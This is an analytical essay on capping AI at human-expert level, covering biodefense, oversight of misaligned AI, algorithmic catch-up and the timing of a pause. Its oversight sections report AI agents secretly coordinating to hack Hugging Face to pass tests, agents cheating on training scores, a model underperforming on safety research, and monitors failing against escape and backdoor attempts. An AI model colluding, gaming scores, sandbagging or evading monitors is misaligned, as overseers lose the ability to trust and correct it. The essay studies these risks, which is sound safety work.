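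### Diseases beyond expert skill

Superhuman AI would matter most against an engineered virus that was as hard to vaccinate against as HIV. Expert-level AIs could propose millions of candidate vaccines, but laboratories could test only a small fraction of them. A system that could reliably pick the right one would save years, and extra staff or planning could not substitute for it.

It is unclear whether greater intelligence would be enough to build such a system, because building it would also require data about cells, immune systems and diseases that nobody has collected yet. In Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), an expert named Guerra calls for "biodata factories" to produce the data needed to cure diseases, with access to the most dangerous datasets limited to legitimate scientists. Laboratories could collect this data under a ceiling, and human-level AI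 could run many of the experiments. A narrow model trained on the results might then exceed human ability at predicting immune responses, so how much a ceiling hindered defenders would depend partly on whether it exempted such models.

A ceiling would also limit attackers to diseases that expert-level AI could design. If one of those diseases were still much easier to make than to cure, defenders would have to keep its reproduction number below 1 without a vaccine. For a virus with an initial reproduction number of 6, filters, tests and isolation would have to prevent nearly nine-tenths of transmission.

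## Detecting misaligned AI with human-level overseers

A misaligned AI is both the attacker and one of the systems that a ceiling limits. A criminal gang might get around the ceiling with a stolen or secretly trained model, but an AI in a compliant data center is no more capable than the rules allow. A ceiling also gives overseers a chance to catch up, because without one each new model may be stronger than any AI that people have already learned to trust.

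The ceiling also rules out superhuman overseers, but defenders may not lose much. Before relying on such an overseer, they would have to establish that it wasn't misaligned itself, which is the kind of problem they wanted it to solve.

The overseer and the suspect are only roughly equal in ability, though. A TED-AI has expert ability in nearly every field, so it knows more than any one person who checks its work. It may also be more capable than the AI overseers people trust most, since those will often be older models with a longer track record.

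### Strengths and weaknesses of the overseers

Developers can examine an AI far more closely than the police can examine a human suspect. They can record the internal activity behind every answer and look for patterns that accompany deception. They can also test the same saved version of a model repeatedly without it remembering earlier tests. If a model misbehaves in one situation in 1,000, 3,000 varied tests have about a 95 percent chance of catching it at least once. But if the model can tell tests from real work, it could behave well in all of them, however many developers run.

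A developer can run many copies of an AI overseer at once, but there may be just as many copies of the AI being overseen. Suppose a million AIs each take 1,000 actions a day, and a monitor wrongly flags one harmless action in 1,000. The monitor would raise about a million false alarms a day. If one person can review 100 alarms a day, the developer would need 10,000 reviewers, so in practice other AIs would do most of the reviewing.

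People can struggle with much smaller volumes. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes AI-run research projects at the organization Arcadia Impact. Each project produced a couple of hundred batches of code changes full of jargon, and researchers who looked through the logs often got wrong impressions.

Adding overseers also achieves little if they all make the same mistakes. If one overseer catches 80 percent of harmful actions, five overseers with independent errors would together miss about 0.03 percent. But if all five share a blind spot that covers 5 percent of harmful actions, they would still miss about 5 percent.

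Raffaello Fornasiere and colleagues found a shared blind spot of this kind in activation oracles, which are language models trained to describe another model's internal activity in words. They built oracles from models with a planted fixation on either Italian food or military submarines. Each oracle detected the other fixation but often missed its own, according to MINT Research's *Alignment and Control* (2026). An overseer built from a different model should avoid this problem, unless the two models had very similar training.

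A single failure of oversight could be disastrous. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) consider a case where oversight fails with probability p in each period and any failure means permanent loss of control. The chance of keeping control for n periods is then (1 − p)^n. If p is 1 percent a month, the chance of keeping control throughout a five-year pause is about 55 percent.

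A human-level ceiling makes permanent loss of control less likely, because an escaped AI would face many others as capable as itself. But it might copy itself widely or help someone train a successor above the ceiling.

### Four oversight games

Scalable oversight is a set of methods that let weaker overseers, human or AI, judge the work of stronger AI. In debate, for example, two AIs argue opposite sides of a question before a weaker judge, in the hope that each will expose the other's errors. Engels and colleagues studied how well such methods work as the gap in ability grows. They had language models play four games in which a "Guard" tries to stop a "Houdini" from defeating oversight.

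| Game | The Guard's task | Estimated success when Houdini is 400 points stronger |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Work out which player is secretly eliminating the others | 13.5% |
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden malfunction in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Keep a fictional company's AI from escaping | 9.4% |

The points are Elo ratings, which come from chess. Each model received one rating as a Guard and another as a Houdini in each game. If the Guard's rating is G and the Houdini's is H, the Guard's chance of winning is 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)). The Guard wins 50 percent of the time when the ratings are equal and about 9 percent of the time when it is 400 points behind.

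The gap in the table is the difference in general ability, which Engels and colleagues measured using scores from a public site where people compare chatbots. They fitted lines for how skill at each game rises with general ability, and used them to estimate the Guard's chances. The Guard's success rate generally falls further as the gap widens. Debate looks much better than the other games only because a judge who guesses at random is right half the time.

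Some of these estimates probably describe models stronger than those tested. In the Backdoor Code games, even the strongest Houdinis rarely succeeded much more than 50 percent of the time against the weakest Guards. An estimated 10 percent success rate for Guards is therefore hard to explain unless the fitted lines extend well beyond the tested models.

The slopes of the lines are more informative about a ceiling than the percentages, because they show what happens when both sides improve together. In Mafia, Debate and Wargames, greater general ability helped Guards more than Houdinis. If that continues up to human level, overseers could do worse under a low ceiling than under a higher one, even when both sides have equal AI.

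Backdoor Code showed the opposite pattern, which is worrying because AI now writes so much software. But the smarter Houdinis did better because their backdoors worked more often, not because they hid them better. An expert programmer would nearly always write a working backdoor, so this advantage may run out before AI reaches the ceiling.

The games are also much simpler than real oversight. The Houdinis were following instructions to deceive, and describing an escape to a narrator is much easier than carrying one out. Many of the backdoors would have been obvious to a human. A misaligned expert with months to plan might do far better, but a Guard who could inspect the Houdini's internal activity might too.

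### Searching for a planted goal

Alignment auditing researchers have no supply of naturally misaligned human-level AIs to practice on, so they train a hidden goal or habit into a model and test whether investigators can find it.

Samuel Marks and colleagues published the best-known test of this kind in 2025. One group trained a language model to exploit known errors in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. It also trained the model not to reveal this objective. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it, and three found the hidden objective.

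Their success relied heavily on samples of the training data, and the team that had no samples failed, according to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a research plan from Google DeepMind. Developers who audit their own models have this data, but an inspector from a rival country might not. The data may also reveal less when a goal develops by accident, because nobody will have written documents or examples that point to it.

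In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger version of the test. They used two methods to plant each of 14 behaviors, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty to a country, and two methods to train the models not to confess, which gave 56 models. An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then submitted ten guesses about its planted behavior. It succeeded if any guess was right.

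The investigator succeeded in 35.5 percent of its runs with ordinary chat alone, and in 58 percent with the best extra tool. That tool used another model to write many varied text openings and had the suspect continue them outside the usual chat format.

Access to a model's internals is the overseers' most distinctive advantage, but in this test, tools that use it helped less than asking better questions. On models that had learned their behavior from documents describing it and had the milder training against confession, these tools raised average success from 40.2 to 46.9 percent. On models that had learned from example conversations, they made almost no difference. One tool meant to push the suspect model toward honesty reduced overall success to 22.3 percent.

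Results also depended greatly on how the researchers had planted the behavior. The best tool succeeded in more than 80 percent of runs on models trained on documents, but most of its benefit disappeared on models trained on example conversations and given the stronger training against confession. Nobody knows which kind a naturally misaligned AI would resemble more.

Better investigators could probably improve on these numbers. Sheshadri and colleagues found that their investigator sometimes underused a tool, mistook noise for evidence or failed to draw the right conclusion from a good clue. Haiku 4.5 is one of Anthropic's smaller models, and an expert-level investigator should make fewer of these mistakes. However, under a human-level ceiling it would also face expert-level suspects. The test was also easier than a real audit because the investigator knew there was something to find, whereas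 a real auditor has to decide whether a model has a hidden goal at all.

### Agents that cooperated unnoticed

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, showed that AI below the proposed ceiling can already cooperate in ways its developer didn't intend. OpenAI was testing the hacking skill of tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 of the agents found a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days, and about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI didn't know that its agents were hacking Hugging Face, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

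Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI, and Greenblatt works for the safety group Redwood Research. They concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test would score them. Many had tasks that were accidentally impossible and were looking for a way to pass anyway. The agents divided the work among teams, and one sent out hundreds of assignments. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. The agents could do all this just to pass a test, without a long-term plan to escape human control.

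The incident is evidence against expecting AIs to report one another. By the afternoon of 11 July, the vast majority of the agents then using the message board were taking part in the attack, even though they recognized that it went beyond their assigned tasks. But nobody had asked these agents to watch the others, and agents with that job might behave differently.

Even after the attack, investigators struggled with the volume of evidence: about 1,300 extremely long records of individual agents' actions and reasoning. Wijk and colleagues had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable, and they used about $400,000 in computing credits. METR separately reported in October that OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents had gaps.

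An attentive human-level overseer might have caught these agents quite early, because their written reasoning often described what they were doing. But an AI that expected someone to read its reasoning might be less open, and such groups would have many more opportunities to form in a population of millions.

### AI as a safety researcher

One reason for a ceiling is to give AI time to help solve alignment. Two studies from August 2026 suggest that current models are much better at some parts of this work than at others.

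In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 try to fix ten failures in small open models with about 2 to 7 billion parameters. Existing tests can measure all ten, which include deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and leaking private information. Each agent proposed a training method, tried it for about half an hour on one chip and saw the score, then repeated this for up to 48 hours. The best methods reduced all ten failures. They also worked on tests the agents hadn't seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

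In Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, twenty-eight experienced researchers proposed fixes for seven of the failures, and the agents beat the researchers' best idea on all seven. For deception, the agents closed 85 percent of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score, while the human researchers closed 20 percent.

The contest wasn't even, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The human researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea but couldn't revise it after seeing results, while the agents' score was the best of about 150 attempts. The agents also tried to cheat in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by rerunning the same method to get a luckier score. Another AI caught these cases, but the agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection.

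Judging research is a different skill from raising a score. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could choose the better of two safety research proposals, using 92 pairs in which an experienced researcher had clearly preferred one. The best model, Fable 5, agreed with the researcher 60 percent of the time, and the worst about 41 percent. Other human researchers were estimated to agree 77 percent of the time. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents.

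With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way. Part of the weakness may also be easy to fix. Models paid too much attention to whether a proposal answered the question that prompted it, despite instructions not to. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, accuracy rose by 17 points on the 18 pairs in which both proposals shared a question.

The human results may be more worrying for supporters of a ceiling. Researchers reached 77 percent only on pairs where the original judge felt confident, had discussed the proposals with a colleague and saw a large difference in quality. Before the discussions, and with less confident judgments included, they agreed only 53 percent of the time, hardly better than chance. An AI that judged safety research as well as these experts often couldn't tell a good plan from a bad one. Running more copies of it would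 help mainly if they could do experiments to settle the question.

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that automated research could convince people that a severely misaligned AI is safe, even if the AIs doing the research aren't sabotaging it. The danger is greatest in tasks that people find hard to check. Because these AIs share training methods and data, they will tend to make similar mistakes, so many studies that agree may look like stronger evidence than they are.

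A misaligned AI could also sabotage safety research. GPT-6 Astra completed 40 percent fewer tasks when they looked like safety research than when they looked like capabilities work, according to SnipVote's *GPT-6 Astra sabotages AI safety efforts* (2026), an AI-written summary of a report by OpenAI. A developer that relied on such a model could make slower progress than it realized for much of a pause.

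### When the ceiling lifts

However long a ceiling lasts, someone eventually has to decide whether the first system above it is safe. This is the exit problem. Every person and AI available to judge that system will be less capable than it is. Years of experience with human-level AI may be a poor guide, because a stronger system might recognize tests that fooled its predecessors or hide its goals in ways no overseer would think of.

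Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* defines an "alignment MVP" as an AI that can safely do alignment research at least as well as top human experts. A ceiling at human-expert level permits such an AI. With it, people could make at least as much progress as they would have alone, and much faster. But human researchers alone might not have solved alignment even with a great deal of time.

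Early experiments in using a weaker AI to help align a stronger one are encouraging. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which is slightly more capable. After about 60 hours, Sonnet 5's best attempt scored 65 percent on an automated audit for the same ten failures, compared with 72 percent for the released version of Opus 4.8, which had all of Anthropic's usual alignment training.

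In another experiment, described in Wen, Qiu and colleagues' *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, AI agents looked for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. On one dataset, the agents recovered 97 percent of the performance a model gains from training on correct answers, according to Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers*. This took 800 hours of agent research and cost about $18,000.

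Both experiments measured success in ways that may not be available for the first superhuman system. Wen and colleagues could compare their results with a model trained on the correct answers. For a superhuman system, perhaps nobody will have correct answers to the questions that matter most, such as what it would do if it could no longer be stopped. An audit for ten known failures could also miss a new one.

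One response is to raise the ceiling in small steps. A trusted AI oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next, and so on. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight. Every step has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step.

In their model, small steps help only under certain conditions. Suppose the new system is 400 points above the ceiling in general ability, and each extra point adds one point of skill at both overseeing and evading. The table shows how the chance that oversight succeeds depends on the overseer's advantage in a contest between equally capable AIs.

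| Overseer's lead when both AIs are equally capable | One step of 400 points | Two steps of 200 | Four steps of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9% | 6% | 2% |
| 400 points | 50% | 58% | 52% |
| 800 points | 91% | 94% | 93% |

If overseers have no advantage over AIs of equal capability, dividing an increase in AI capability into steps makes failure more likely, because each step is another chance to fail. A large advantage helps far more than any choice of step size. Before lifting the ceiling, governments would therefore want overseers who can easily detect misalignment in AIs of their own level. A pause is a good time to train and test these overseers, for example by having them audit models with planted goals.

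Even the best figures in the table would be alarming for a decision this important, since a 94 percent chance of success leaves a 6 percent chance of failure. The calculation also assumes the steps are independent, but in practice a misaligned AI that passed one inspection would help carry out the next.

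## How the height and duration of the ceiling change the balance

Defenders can use the time under a ceiling to finish building protections against the attacks that permitted AI makes possible. But violators can also use that time to reach the ceiling and perhaps pass it, and other dangers continue in the meantime. The balance among these effects depends on how high the ceiling is and how long it lasts.

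### Adaptation buffers with and without a ceiling

The best AI gets more expensive to train each year, but any given level of ability gets cheaper once somebody has reached it. Helen Toner's 2025 idea of an adaptation buffer rests on this difference. Toner imagines a world in which the amount of uranium needed for a bomb keeps falling. Inspectors could at first watch a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Similarly, an AI task that takes a world-class computing cluster today may run on a gaming chip a couple of years later.

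The buffer is the time when defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do. Toner wants governments to use it for large projects, such as helping power and water companies rework their security, stockpiling protective equipment and developing antiviral drugs that work against many viruses. The buffer would be longer if developers briefly delayed releasing model weights, or if better forecasts let defenders start sooner.

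A ceiling eventually ends the defenders' head start, but it also stops new threats from arriving. Suppose AI advances one level a year. After a level first appears, attackers get it in two years and defenders need three years to build protections against it. The table compares unrestricted progress with a ceiling that freezes AI at level 3 in year 3.

| Year | Best AI, no ceiling | Attackers' AI, no ceiling | Best AI, ceiling | Attackers' AI, ceiling | Highest level with finished protections |
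|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 6 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a ceiling, defenders always have better AI than attackers, but their protections are always one level behind. With a ceiling, attackers catch up by year 5, and for a dangerous year defenders have neither better AI nor finished protections. From year 6, defenders have protections against everything attackers can do, and those protections keep their value as long as the ceiling holds.

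The ceiling has to last long enough for this to happen. If a protection took ten years to build, as cleaner air in most buildings might, defenders would finish in year 13, after eight years of exposure. Permitted AI keeps getting cheaper, so more attackers can afford it each year. A software fix works against any number of attackers, but a monitor that stops 99 percent of attempts lets more through as attempts increase, from about one when there are 100 attempts to about 100 when there are 10,000.

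Toner doubts that adaptation would be enough if AI advanced so fast that several new threats arrived within a few years. A ceiling would prevent that, and defenders would know in advance roughly how capable attackers' AI could become. But Toner doesn't extend the argument for adaptation to AI takeover, because people have no experience of adapting to machines more capable than themselves.

### How fast a violator catches up

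Leakage is the spread of AI capability to projects that don't obey the ceiling. Better training methods and data cause much of it, because they reduce the computing power a violator needs. If the paused leaders have k times as much computing power as the violator, and efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, the violator catches up after ln(k) / ln(g) years.

At the 2024 rate that Carlsmith cites, computing requirements halve every eight months, so a violator with a tenth of the leaders' computing power needs about 3.3 halvings, or 27 months, to make up the difference.

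More recent estimates are higher. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from February 2026, Anson Ho guesses that efficiency improves about tenfold a year, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure lies between twofold and fiftyfold. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a higher estimate. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favors an international halt to frontier AI development.

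| Estimate | Yearly gain in efficiency | Catch-up time with a tenth of the computing power | With a hundredth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low end of Epoch AI's range | 2× | 40 months | 80 months |
| 2024 estimate used by Carlsmith | 2.8× | 27 months | 53 months |
| Epoch AI's best guess | 10× | 12 months | 24 months |
| High end of Epoch AI's range | 50× | 7 months | 14 months |
| MIRI's estimate | 60× | 7 months | 13 months |

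By the end of a five-year pause like Plan A's, a project would need about 1/180 of the original computing power to match the ceiling if the requirement fell at the 2024 rate. If it fell tenfold each year, the project would need 1/100,000.

Governments could respond by lowering the amount of computing power they allow. If reaching the ceiling takes 10^27 operations at first, then at the tenfold rate it would take only 10^22 after five years. One H100 chip running at 40 percent of its peak speed could in principle perform that many in under ten months. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) concludes that controls on computing power would probably become infeasible if a single consumer chip were enough to train a dangerous model.

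But these rates come from a period when computing power was growing rapidly and many companies were working on better AI. A small secret project might improve much more slowly. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88 percent of its estimated gains, on a logarithmic scale, to two changes that both help more as computing power grows. One was the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16.

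The largest advances also took a lot of computing power to develop and test, according to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*. A violator could copy a published advance but would struggle to discover the next one on a few hidden chips.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on combinations of public methods and data from 2019 to 2025. Over that period, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, the total gain is about 44-fold, or only 1.9-fold a year. However, their models were much smaller than frontier models, and companies' private methods may have improved faster.

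Catching up with the ceiling is also easier than passing it. Developers can train a weaker model on a stronger one's outputs, which can save a lot of computing power. A violator could use this shortcut to reach the ceiling but not to pass it, because there would be no model above the ceiling to copy.

Human-level AI could make up for some of these difficulties. Barnett points out that training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, while running it takes only a few. A violator who stole an expert-level model could therefore use it to do research on a small hidden cluster. Restrictions on human researchers would do little to stop this.

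Recent data from OpenAI may reflect such an acceleration. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text before later training teaches it to be an assistant. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, find that the loss of OpenAI's models has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. But the forum user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI may have just fixed old problems with scaling up its models and applied two years of delayed research at once. Such a jump would be weak evidence of how fast a violator could improve.

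Cooperation can also increase leakage. Carlsmith warns that if countries share technical secrets to let others judge whether their next model is safe, those secrets may reach illicit projects. Plan A's published algorithms would carry the same risk. Carlsmith still thinks a large coalition could be reasonably confident of preventing world-ending AI for at least a few years, but is much less hopeful about preventing it for decades.

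### Defending against a violator above the ceiling

AI defenders held at human level would probably outnumber a violator's AIs. Parrack estimates that America's ninefold advantage over China in computing power would allow several AI defenders for every Chinese AI attacker. If China used half its computing power for research, the United States could match that research and still have about 17 times as much computing power left as China for running AI.

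Defenders' numbers help less if the violator's AI finds a flaw that no expert would recognize. Even then, defenders might notice what an intruder does after getting in, and some protections, such as air filters and offline backups, don't depend on defenders being smarter than the attacker.

Defenders could also try to stop the violator directly. Carlsmith suggests that an agreement might need the threat of cyberattacks or military strikes behind it, and that countries could build approved data centers where others could easily attack them. Attacks work best against a known site. A violator with a small hidden cluster might do a lot of damage before anyone found it, and a strike on the wrong target could start a war.

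As a last resort, the compliant countries could lift the ceiling for themselves. With ten times the violator's computing power, they could probably overtake it, but not immediately. The largest training runs take three to four months, according to outside estimates that gw cites, and safety tests would take more time. Developers would be under pressure to skip those tests, so a violation could lead to the hasty development that the ceiling was meant to prevent.

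These responses are most promising if the violator's AI is only slightly above the ceiling. An AI far above it might hide its work, sabotage the response or persuade people not to respond at all. Inspectors therefore need to find violators early, even if their first models don't seem dangerous.

### What each year of delay has to achieve

In Carlsmith's accounting, described earlier, delay is worthwhile as long as it reduces the risk from misaligned AI by more than the background risk it adds. Carlsmith puts the background risk of human extinction or a comparable disaster from causes other than AI at about 0.1 percent a year, or about 1 percent over ten years. For individuals, the average risk of death is about 0.75 percent a year. Even if safe superintelligence would eliminate both risks, a year's delay would need to reduce the risk from misaligned AI by only 0.1 to 1 percentage point. Carlsmith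 thinks such yearly reductions may stop being achievable if a delay lasts for decades.

Better defenses make waiting less dangerous. The table shows three cases for a five-year delay in which the yearly risk of catastrophe from causes other than superintelligence starts at 1 percent, ten times Carlsmith's figure. All three cases assume that safe superintelligence would have removed this risk, and that building superintelligence immediately carries a 20 percent risk of catastrophe.

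| Yearly risk of another catastrophe | Total risk over five years | AI risk after the delay must be below |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at 1% | 4.9% | 15.9% |
| Halves each year | 1.9% | 18.4% |
| Doubles each year | 28% | No reduction is enough |

In the first case, the world has a 95.1 percent chance (0.99^5) of getting through the five years, so AI risk has to fall to 15.9 percent to keep the overall chance of success at 80 percent. If defenses halve the other risk each year, a much smaller reduction in AI risk is enough. But if the other risk doubles each year, for example because more people learn to make pathogens, the delay does more harm than good even if it makes AI perfectly safe.

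The answer also depends on how much danger superintelligence would remove. Carlsmith thinks the first years after safe superintelligence might still be quite dangerous. If so, the world would face some of the same risk with or without a delay, so less of the risk during a delay should count against waiting.

Binder's 2021 model of this trade-off, *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, suggests that accepting an AI risk of a few percent could be rational for humanity. In the model, waiting is worthwhile only while each year's proportional increase in the chance of a safe transition exceeds that year's background risk. If the chance of a safe transition is 80 percent and the background risk is 1 percent a year, another year of waiting must raise that chance by at least 0.8 percentage points to be worthwhile.

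This is a problem for anyone who wants near-certainty before lifting a ceiling. Suppose the risk from AI has fallen to 1 percent. Eliminating it would justify keeping the ceiling for about ten more years at Carlsmith's background risk, but only about one if the background risk were 1 percent a year.

### Bostrom's case for a short pause

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) makes a similar calculation but counts only the interests of people alive today. He assumes that the average person has 40 years left to live, and that safe superintelligence would extend this to about 1,400 years by keeping everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. If superintelligence would kill everyone with probability x, launching it immediately increases average life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any x below about 97 percent.

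That result compares launching immediately with never launching, so it doesn't count against a temporary ceiling. Bostrom also models how long to wait. In these models, the best delay is usually less than ten years, and it is longest when safety improves at a moderate rate. If safety improves very quickly, the risk soon becomes low enough to accept, and if it improves very slowly, waiting achieves little.

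Bostrom expects safety to improve fastest once researchers can study the system they plan to deploy. In his model, progress is very rapid for weeks or months, fairly fast for about another year, moderate for several years and then very slow. He therefore often favors moving quickly to AI that is ready to deploy and then pausing briefly, a strategy he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". A ceiling based on this strategy would be high and last months or a few years. But Bostrom assumes this pattern of progress, and a different pattern could favor an earlier or longer pause.

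The ceiling could affect how long people should wait. Bostrom thinks that if death rates change sharply as AI nears the ceiling, they are more likely to rise than fall, partly because of new weapons. But if medicine cut age-related decline by 90 percent, waiting 50 years would carry less risk of death than waiting ten years does now. Human-level AI could help develop such treatments, although clinical trials would still take time.

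Bostrom also finds that letting safety tests determine the length of a pause is better than fixing a date in advance. Developers can then launch a system sooner if it keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing. This depends on tests that the AI can't pass by deception, and designing such tests is the central difficulty of the exit problem.

Carlsmith disputes Bostrom's estimate of how many people would die during a delay. Bostrom uses a death rate of 2.5 percent a year, which corresponds to an average of 40 years left to live. The actual rate is about 0.75 percent, because many people are still young. Over five years, about 12 percent of people would die at Bostrom's rate and about 4 percent at the actual rate. The actual rate seems more appropriate for a short pause, although it would rise as the population aged.

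Other critics object to the approach itself. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, calls Bostrom's support for faster AI development abhorrent under present circumstances. A commenter on the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* argues that the calculation assumes away almost all the moral and practical problems, and that people will cite it anyway to support acceleration. Bostrom replies that the interests of existing people may be one part of a broader view, not the only correct standard.

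The largest omission is future generations, whose interests Bostrom left for later work. Extinction would prevent all of them from living, while a few years' delay would probably do them little harm. Including their interests therefore favors a longer pause, unless the delay itself creates a large risk of extinction.

### A lower or a higher ceiling

The best argument for a low ceiling comes from biology. Expert-level AI could help attackers design a pathogen, while defenders would still have to wait for clinical trials, factories and equipment to be installed. A ceiling below that level would hinder attackers more than defenders, at least until defenders needed AI to design a difficult treatment.

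The case for a higher ceiling is stronger in software. AI already finds more flaws than maintainers can fix, so a ceiling at the current level would preserve that backlog. Better AI could check more reports, write more reliable patches and prove more programs correct. It would also help attackers, but the defenders' work would last longer than the attackers' gains.

A lower ceiling limits AIs that may be misaligned, but it also limits the AIs that oversee them and do safety research. In three of the four oversight games described earlier, overseers gained more from general ability than the AIs trying to evade them did. If that trend continues, it is a reason to prefer a higher ceiling, but a failure of oversight would also be more dangerous there.

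Some supporters of a pause think stopping at human level would be much harder than stopping sooner. Human-level AI would be extremely valuable, so companies would have more reason to keep going and more money for lobbying. Developers would have to give up sure profits to avoid an uncertain danger, which would tempt them to underestimate it. Society might also have changed so much by then that plans made today would no longer work.

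AI good enough to speed up safety research could also speed up capabilities research. It might help capabilities more, because progress there is easier to measure. The August 2026 studies of automated safety research partly support this concern, since AI agents did very well when they could see a score but had trouble judging which research proposals were better. Secret research would also be harder to catch if one person with a good model could replace a team of experts.

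However, political support for a pause might grow as AI improves. If AI took many people's jobs, the public might demand limits that it wouldn't support today. The philosopher Toby Ord expects an agreement between the United States and China to become more plausible as the danger becomes visible in existing systems, according to *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*. Stopping sooner would also mean working on alignment without human-level AI, and Carlsmith considers using such AI for alignment a key use of the time.

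Another reason to stop sooner is that a violator would then need more time to reach a dangerous level. Nuclear experts call this time breakout time, and the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran aimed to keep it at a year or more. Suppose the AI industry makes training ten times as efficient each year, but an isolated violator can only double efficiency each year. If the industry stopped one year earlier, the violator would need about 3.3 years to make that year's progress alone. It would need less time if it had human-level AI to help, so a ceiling below the point where AI can automate research would be easier to enforce.

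Governments can prepare to enforce a ceiling before they choose its height. Barnett recommends acting early to keep the option of restraining AI, since chips are much harder to find after they have spread. With monitoring in place, governments could set the ceiling below human level if violators seemed close, or above it if they had good evidence that defenders would benefit.

They would also need a reliable way to measure the height. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that AI companies use pretraining loss to compare models and set shared safety standards. Kaplan (2026), his counterpart at Anthropic, considers loss useful but not enough on its own to set a limit. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* explains that this is partly because loss does not account for reinforcement learning, the later training that teaches models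 to solve problems and write code.

*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives an example of what a ceiling based only on pretraining loss could miss. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss, but they scored 127 and 149 on a general index of capability, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.
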